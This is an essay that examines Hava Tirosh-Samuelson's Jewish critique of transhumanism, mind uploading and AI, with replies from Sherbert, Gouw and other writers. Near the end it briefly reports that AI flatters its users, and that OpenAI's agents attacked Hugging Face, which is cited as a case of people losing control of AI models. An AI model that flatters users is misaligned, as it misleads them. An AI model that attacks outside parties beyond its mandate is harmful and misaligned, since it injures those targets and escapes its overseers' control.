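Tirosh-Samuelson acknowledges that Maimonides seems to side with the transhumanists. Following Aristotle, he conceived of God as a mind that eternally thinks itself. He thought a few highly developed human minds might attain such perfect knowledge that they would enjoy endless intellectual activity without a body. She asks whether this made him the first transhumanist and answers "Not really". Even Moses, whom he placed in a class of his own, remained human, neither God nor one of the Separate Intellects, the philosophers' version of angels. Moses also translated what he understood into laws that guide action. Maimonides thus kept the boundary between human and divine, which she accuses transhumanists of trying to erase.

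This clears Maimonides of wanting to turn people into gods, but he still treats the intellect as bodiless. In the passage in Sefaria's *Artificial Intelligence*, he locates the image of God in intellectual perception and expressly not in "the properties and shape" of the human body. Tirosh-Samuelson bases much of her defence of the body on the image of God, and Maimonides' view of that image does not support her.

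Tirosh-Samuelson could have drawn a sharper contrast between Maimonides and Kurzweil. Maimonides thinks that what survives of a person is the understanding of eternal truths they have gained. Kurzweil wants to preserve the whole personality, including memories that have nothing to do with eternal truths. Maimonides's view therefore offers little support for uploading, but it does challenge her claim that a human being is essentially embodied. Older sources support that claim better. Weiss, in *Embodied Cognition in Classical Rabbinic Literature*, finds a "profoundly nondualistic" account of body and soul in classical rabbinic thought. Tirosh-Samuelson is choosing the early rabbis and Maimonides's critics over Maimonides, as a Jewish thinker may, but another Jew could choose differently.

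### Whether the copy would be me

Her most direct objection to uploading doesn't rely on Jewish sources. She told Ted Peters in the Patheos interview that being "me" requires a body, so anything of her in cyberspace would be "only a digital representation of me". She offers little argument for this, and many philosophers would disagree. John Locke tied personal identity to consciousness, and Derek Parfit later developed a theory of psychological continuity. On this kind of view, tomorrow's person is me because his memories, intentions and character connect with mine in the right way. My body matters because it normally carries them. If a computer could carry them instead, the upload would have a claim to be me.

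The usual difficulty with uploading is duplication. A computer could run two copies that both remembered my childhood, and they could not both be me, because they would be two different people. If the scan left me unharmed, most people would say that I was the person who had been scanned and not either of the copies, which favours Tirosh-Samuelson's view. Parfit accepted that identity fails in such cases, but he concluded that identity is not what matters in survival. Tirosh-Samuelson would still have to explain why someone who shares my memories and carries on my plans is a bad substitute for me. *AI Personhood from the Perspective of Jewish Philosophy* (Navon, 2025) defines a person by a human soul or human-level consciousness, so a conscious upload could be a person even if it was not me.

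Resurrection makes Tirosh-Samuelson's position harder to defend. If God rebuilds a body that decayed centuries ago, something other than unbroken physical existence must make it the same person's body. Many Jews would say that the soul does this, but she says that what makes people more than machines does not belong to "a disembodied substance called 'soul'". Without a soul to connect the two bodies, God would seem to be restoring the person from a pattern, which is close to what Kurzweil proposes.

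In *Artificial Brains in Jewish Thought*, the Orthodox rabbi Gil Student (2026) approaches the problem through the soul. He imagines surgeons replacing a patient's brain with a computer that preserves his memories and personality. Afterwards, the man recognises his family and goes back to work. The Talmud compares the soul's presence in the body to God's presence in the world, and Student takes this to mean that the soul fills every organ without any organ containing it. He also cites the view of Malbim, a nineteenth-century commentator, that the soul operates through the organs as its instruments. On those premises, replacing the brain would not by itself make the patient a different person.

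Student's patient is a harder case for Tirosh-Samuelson than Kurzweil's upload because he keeps almost all of his body, including his face and hands. If she says he has become someone else, she has to treat the brain as the seat of the person, which brings her closer to the people she criticises. But if she says he is the same man, she has to allow that a computer can do a brain's work without loss of identity.

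### The face of Garry Kasparov

She also thinks that treating people as information erases what is particular to them, since much of what makes a person distinct is their body, "unlike any other". A follower of Kurzweil could reply that a sufficiently detailed pattern would include every peculiarity. Her better argument is that people's mistakes and awkwardness are valuable because they make people free and unpredictable, and help them feel for others who are just as imperfect. An engineer trying to improve a mind might well remove these traits first.

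In 2008 Tirosh-Samuelson illustrated this in Religion Dispatches with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten the chess champion Garry Kasparov. She wrote that the machine could not even recognise Kasparov's face. That was true of Deep Blue, which IBM had built to play chess, but ordinary phones now recognise their owners' faces. Her argument doesn't rely on the remark, though. She was claiming that Kasparov makes choices that matter to other people, and his importance to them doesn't depend on what a computer can identify. In the Metanexus essay she refers instead to Emmanuel Levinas, the French-Jewish philosopher for whom another person's face is the source of moral obligation. A phone doesn't take on that obligation by matching a face to a name.

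### Rosenzweig on death and love

Turner and Shifman Berman (2022), in *Franz Rosenzweig's Concept of Redemption*, build a related critique on *The Star of Redemption*, the main work of the German-Jewish philosopher Franz Rosenzweig (1886–1929). Rosenzweig begins with the fear of death. This fear first makes someone a self, and no general theory can dissolve it because each person faces it alone. Love interrupts the fear for a moment. When the fear returns, the person knows that love is possible and hopes for it again. Those who have confronted their own mortality are ready to receive love. Turner and Shifman Berman conclude that the world transhumanists imagine has no place for it.

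This objection is weak against de Grey, whose patients could still die and might fear death more because they would have more to lose. It is stronger against an upload that keeps a spare copy of itself. Turner and Shifman Berman also claim that transhumanists in general believe mortal human beings are worthless. This is unfair to de Grey, who insists that "old people are people too" (quoted in Cato Unbound's *Eros and Thanatos*, 2007).

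Turner and Shifman Berman disagree with Tirosh-Samuelson about how to read Rosenzweig. She and the philosopher Norbert Samuelson had taken him to mean that redemption comes only at the end of time, when God's eternity reabsorbs everything that exists. That reading would make him an odd defender of finite life. Turner and Shifman Berman think he meant that redemption can happen at any moment between mortal people. They admit that no reasoning can decide whether a mortal life, with its suffering, is better than a synthetic existence that combines human biology with AI. They say philosophers also can't prove that existing is better than not existing.

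## Judging technology that promises salvation, including AI

Tirosh-Samuelson thinks transhumanists expect technology to redeem the human race, though a person could want 500 years of life or a mind upload without expecting that. Her description of their hope became harsher over a decade. She called it a secularist faith in 2012, techno-idolatry in 2021 and false messianism in 2022. In 2026 she applied much of the same criticism to AI.

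### A secularist faith

Most transhumanists regard their movement as an extension of secular humanism, and many are atheists. Tirosh-Samuelson argued in 2012 that they had kept several religious hopes but changed the means of fulfilling them. Like many religious believers, they pursue perfection, want to end poverty and sickness, and expect history to reach a glorious conclusion. They look to engineers to achieve this, whereas believers look to prayer, ritual, moral discipline and God's intervention.

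She took her closest comparison from Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion who writes about "Apocalyptic AI". Ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers felt like strangers in a corrupt world and expected God to replace it with a new one. Geraci finds the same pattern in Kurzweil, with evolution in God's place and cyberspace as the purified world. Kurzweil, who was born a Jew, has speculated about using technology to resurrect his father.

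Tirosh-Samuelson admits that whether transhumanism is a religion depends on how one defines religion. She counts it as one because it has leaders, authoritative texts, values and a story about where history is going. Communism would meet much the same criteria, and she compares the two. The label helps explain why people find transhumanism attractive, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. She didn't claim it did, since she ended the 2012 article by asking readers to understand the movement, including its "deep yearning to transcend human biological existence". She needed a theological argument to say that transhumanists had sinned by moving religious hopes onto machines.

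### Idolatry as substitution

In *The Paradoxes of Transhumanism*, which Sherbert quotes at length, Tirosh-Samuelson defines idolatry as an error of substitution. The worshipper puts a made thing in God's place and treats it as the god itself, no longer as a sign of the god. She argues that transhumanists do this when they credit machines with the power to save. She thinks the wider public does something similar when it reveres Steve Jobs, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg along with their products. Meanwhile, their companies turn users into data and sell it. People come to resemble the lifeless devices they have made, which echoes what Psalm 115 says about the makers of idols.

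In the Patheos interview, Tirosh-Samuelson distinguishes imitating God from being God. Judaism expects people to imitate God, and the Talmud's examples include clothing the naked and visiting the sick. People can do these things while remaining limited creatures, but claiming to be God means no longer accepting those limits. She thinks transhumanists make this claim when they expect technology to turn humans into gods. She concedes that ideas about deification also appear in the ancient Jewish writings about Enoch and in Jewish mysticism, although most forms of Judaism keep God and humanity apart.

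Tirosh-Samuelson's evidence doesn't meet her own definition of idolatry, which concerns what the worshipper believes. People who queue for a new phone don't believe that it is God, and Nick Bostrom published a book in 2014 about the dangers of superintelligent machines, which suggests that he doesn't see them as saviours. She could instead use the looser sense in which, as she says, people have always idolised money, fame and power. Many people do idolise technology in that sense, but then transhumanists are no worse than anyone who is obsessed with money.

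The charge fits best where transhumanists talk about becoming gods, as Giulio Prisco does. Even there, Sherbert thinks "God" is often a metaphor. He also objects to Tirosh-Samuelson's statement that transhumanism rejects a transcendent God, because some Christian transhumanists see enhancement as an extension of God's creative work. She knew the movement had religious members, because she had discussed the Mormon Transhumanist Association in 2012.

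### Sherbert's ritual objects

Sherbert agrees that people can make idols of technology, but he thinks most transhumanist technologies are closer to fetishes, an idea he takes from the French philosopher Jacques Derrida. The word "fetish" comes from *feitiço*, a Portuguese word for a charm that goes back to a Latin word meaning "artificial". Portuguese traders used it for African religious objects. For Sherbert, a fetish is a made thing that connects people with something absent but isn't meant to replace it. It makes up for something they lack while reminding them that they lack it, whereas people who worship an idol believe they have found what they were searching for.

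Sherbert finds such objects in Judaism. The shofar, a ram's horn blown at the New Year and on the Day of Atonement, calls people to repent. Worshippers bind tefillin, small boxes containing passages of the Torah, to their bodies as a sign that God's commandments govern thought and action. Jews revere these objects without worshipping them. He thinks a brain implant or an AI system can likewise carry people's hopes for a different life and leave open what that life will be.

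The comparison with the shofar and tefillin shows that people can attach great hopes to a manufactured object without making it an idol. Tirosh-Samuelson would have to agree, but the comparison doesn't answer her main objection. A Jew who hears the shofar takes it as a summons to return to God, and nobody expects the horn itself to grant forgiveness. Kurzweil, however, expects the uploading machine itself to deliver immortality. Its user also seeks a more powerful version of themselves, while someone wearing tefillin turns toward God.

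The bronze serpent in the Bible is a better test. Moses made it at God's command, and Israelites bitten by snakes looked at it and lived. Centuries later, King Hezekiah broke it into pieces because people were burning incense to it. Only their behaviour had changed, so Sherbert is right that idolatry depends on how people treat an object. But the story also supports Tirosh-Samuelson's worry, because people came to worship an object that was made to heal them.

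Sherbert concedes that a fetish becomes an idol when people treat what it promises as certain. His example is Kurzweil's confident prediction that the Singularity, the point at which machines surpass human intelligence, will arrive by 2045. He and Tirosh-Samuelson therefore agree about Kurzweil, the transhumanist she argues with most. They disagree about people who are less certain than Kurzweil, and Sherbert is fairer to them.

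### A redemption still to come

Certainty about the future is also central to the charge of false messianism. Judaism has a utopian spirit, Tirosh-Samuelson told Peters, but the better future it affirms "remains an aspiration rather than an accomplished reality". Humans can't foresee the remote future because they are not gods, and they can't bring it about without God. Meanwhile, they have duties to the people around them. Jews have practical reasons for this caution. In 1665 and 1666, Jewish communities across Europe and the Ottoman Empire hailed Shabbetai Zvi as the messiah, but he then converted to Islam.

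Transhumanists don't say that redemption has already happened either. Tirosh-Samuelson's disagreement with Kurzweil must therefore be about how confidently he dates it, and about what people might neglect or excuse while they wait. In a 2016 lecture, she faulted transhumanists for speaking of the future as inevitable, imminent and wholly good, according to The Chautauquan Daily's *Tirosh-Samuelson Isn't Down with Transhumanism* (2016). She added that Kurzweil had already put off the Singularity from 2030 to 2045. This seems to be a mistake, since Sherbert cites the 2045 date from both Kurzweil's 2005 book and his 2024 book, though Kurzweil's prediction may still turn out to be wrong.

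Tirosh-Samuelson's position is easier for a religious Jew to accept than the one Sherbert takes from Derrida. For Derrida, a messiah who appeared would risk becoming an idol, so the promise must never be fulfilled. But Maimonides made belief in the messiah's coming an article of faith. Without disputing that belief, Tirosh-Samuelson can say only that nobody should announce a date.

### The 2026 statement on AI

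In the summer of 2026 Peters ran a written debate on whether society should support AI for enhancing humanity "and even generating a posthuman species". Tirosh-Samuelson argued that it should not. She describes the spread of AI into almost every part of life as the triumph of transhumanism. She predicts that AI will first enhance people and then merge them with machines, until biological humans are obsolete.

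She credits AI with some benefits, above all in medicine, but she lists many more harms and cites no studies for any of these claims. She says AI has created a class of politically powerful "tech oligarchs" and helped authoritarian governments watch their critics. In her view, it has also destroyed jobs on a massive scale, deepened inequality, spread deception, made people lonelier, and left young people less creative and less able to think for themselves. She adds that data centres and devices use up water and rare minerals, and that social media have made their users aggressive.

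Her remedies are more moderate than her diagnosis. She wants people to learn about AI and the ideology that she thinks legitimises it. She would regulate the technology, hold its makers accountable for the damage, and tax the companies to compensate people who have lost their livelihoods and people whose work the companies exploited to train their models. She endorses Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, but while he, by her account, wanted the advance toward superintelligence "disarmed", she asks only for careful regulation.

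Tirosh-Samuelson praises medical AI but then writes that AI "is not a life-affirming technology" and "spreads destruction and death". Her earlier question, whether a technology heals, would have let her approve of a diagnostic program and condemn a surveillance system. Her remedies, which include taxation, fit judging each use separately better than they fit her verdict on AI as a whole, since a tax would be an inadequate response to something that only spread death.

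Tirosh-Samuelson mentions idolatry only briefly, to criticise how people venerate the makers of AI, who she says are not gods and will die too. This may be her most useful point about idolatry. Admirers who think a founder is saving the world are unlikely to ask him to pay for the damage, so criticising their reverence could help hold him accountable even if no one literally worships him.

### Gouw's objections

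In his reply, Gouw complains that Tirosh-Samuelson conflates AI with enhancement and posthumanism. He points out that a program that helps doctors diagnose cancer has nothing to do with replacing humanity, and that a neural device that restores movement to a paralysed patient is treatment.

In the 2016 lecture, Tirosh-Samuelson drew a distinction that deals with these examples. She contrasted horizontal transcendence, which makes small improvements to human life as reading glasses do, with vertical transcendence, which tries to end the human condition. Gouw's cases are all horizontal, and her praise for medical AI suggests that she would accept them. But she left the distinction out in 2026, so his complaint is fair. The distinction also wouldn't cover most of what she dislikes about AI. For example, she objects to a chatbot writing a student's essay because of what it does to the student,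 even though this isn't vertical transcendence.

Gouw also finds it ironic that Tirosh-Samuelson criticises transhumanists for believing in inevitable progress, yet describes a destruction that is almost as inevitable. She invites this criticism by writing that enhanced humans "will morph" into posthumans and that the pope's call for regulation may have come too late. But she ends with the command in Deuteronomy to choose life, which makes sense only if people still have a choice. In the Patheos interview she had said that most futuristic scenarios fail to come about, and she could have applied that to her own.

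Gouw adds that inequality, misinformation and exploitation are much older than AI. He blames concentrated capital, militarism and failures of regulation, and would ask who owns AI, who benefits from it and who bears the risks. Tirosh-Samuelson was more careful about causes in 2021, when she said, by Sherbert's account, that digital technologies had intensified social ills but not caused them. In 2026 she often writes as if AI were the cause. But her proposals to tax the companies and hold their owners responsible partly answer Gouw's questions, so she and Gouw disagree more about the causes of these problems than about policy.

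Finally, Gouw says that Tirosh-Samuelson treats human nature as static and makes the preservation of biological humanity a goal in itself. He is right that she wants mortal, embodied people to continue, but she doesn't think they are finished, since she describes perfection as a lifelong effort. Gouw's alternative rests on the Christian doctrine that Christ reveals true human nature and that God may transform people by grace, possibly with help from technology. A Jew has no reason to accept that premise. Gouw and Tirosh-Samuelson both contributed to a volume in which, according to a review by Cruz (2022), Gouw proposed building a Christian systematic theology with transhumanism as its interpretive principle. Even so, Gouw accepts her warnings about self-salvation and false messianism, and he says his comments are not really a rebuttal. Tirosh-Samuelson does not seem to have replied in print.

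### Jobs and education

Evidence from later in 2026 partly supports her claim about massive job losses. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market. The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report lists AI as a possible cause. AI probably didn't start the decline, because ChatGPT was only five months old in April 2023 and few employers had reorganised their work around it.

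They also attribute the gap to employers hiring fewer people, rather than to layoffs. Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, cites similar new data and reports that generative AI has made finding work as hard as in a major recession for some recent graduates, especially in computer science. Tirosh-Samuelson would compensate people who lost their livelihoods, but a graduate who never got a first job has no lost livelihood to claim for.

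Tirosh-Samuelson's claim that AI has undermined education is harder to check, because her concern is creativity and independent thought, which grades and test scores don't measure. In *Jews are having the wrong conversation about artificial intelligence* (2026), the rabbi Max Hollander cites an MIT study that linked extensive use of AI to poorer cognitive functioning. The study supports a warning about heavy use, which is narrower than her claim about education as a whole.

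### Whether transhumanism "gave us AI"

Tirosh-Samuelson writes in the 2026 statement that transhumanism "gave us AI", but she also says that AI grew out of the cybernetics of the 1950s. In her 2012 article, she dated the founding conferences on cybernetics to 1946–1953, a few years before Huxley coined "transhumanism". She noted that Bernal had imagined artificial intelligence in his youth, so the idea of AI is older than the term "transhumanism". Still, she described cybernetics and AI in that article as inspirations for the new worldview, which reverses the cause and effect in her 2026 claim.

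Her claims about the people who fund AI are better supported. Émile Torres, a philosopher and fierce critic of transhumanism, has collected some of their statements. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025), Torres recounts an interview in which the investor Peter Thiel hesitated when asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure. He then said yes, and added that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), Torres quotes a post by Elon Musk that calls spreading superintelligence to the stars a success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer, and many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace humanity.

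Such remarks show that transhumanist hopes motivate some of AI's richest backers, but not that those hopes produced the technology or explain why an insurance company buys it to answer letters. Tirosh-Samuelson's more modest claim, that transhumanism legitimises AI, is easier to defend. But a company that uses AI to save money doesn't need a theory about posthumans, so discrediting transhumanism would do little to help the clerks it no longer hires.

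### Other Jewish responses in 2026

Some strictly Orthodox, or Haredi, leaders are more hostile to AI than Tirosh-Samuelson. Byron (2026), in *The Jewish Case Against AI*, describes a January meeting in Lakewood, New Jersey, where rabbis planned a communal fast against it and argued that Torah study requires human toil, which no machine can do for the student. Other Haredim mocked the proposed ban and said that AI had kosher uses. Tirosh-Samuelson shares the rabbis' fear that people will stop thinking for themselves, but not the worry about impure content that led the head of the Satmar Hasidim to issue an emergency broadcast in May. Gil Student is calmer. In *The AI Age Is Today's Iron Age* (2026), he calls AI a tool that Jews should learn to use for holy purposes, though he warns that it flatters its users and he asks who is guiding it. On policy, Tirosh-Samuelson is closest to Hollander,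 who wants Jews to spend less time on what makes humans unique and to press for safety regulation. His most urgent reason is that people may lose control of AI models, as when OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July, while her statement is mostly about the power of the people who own the models.
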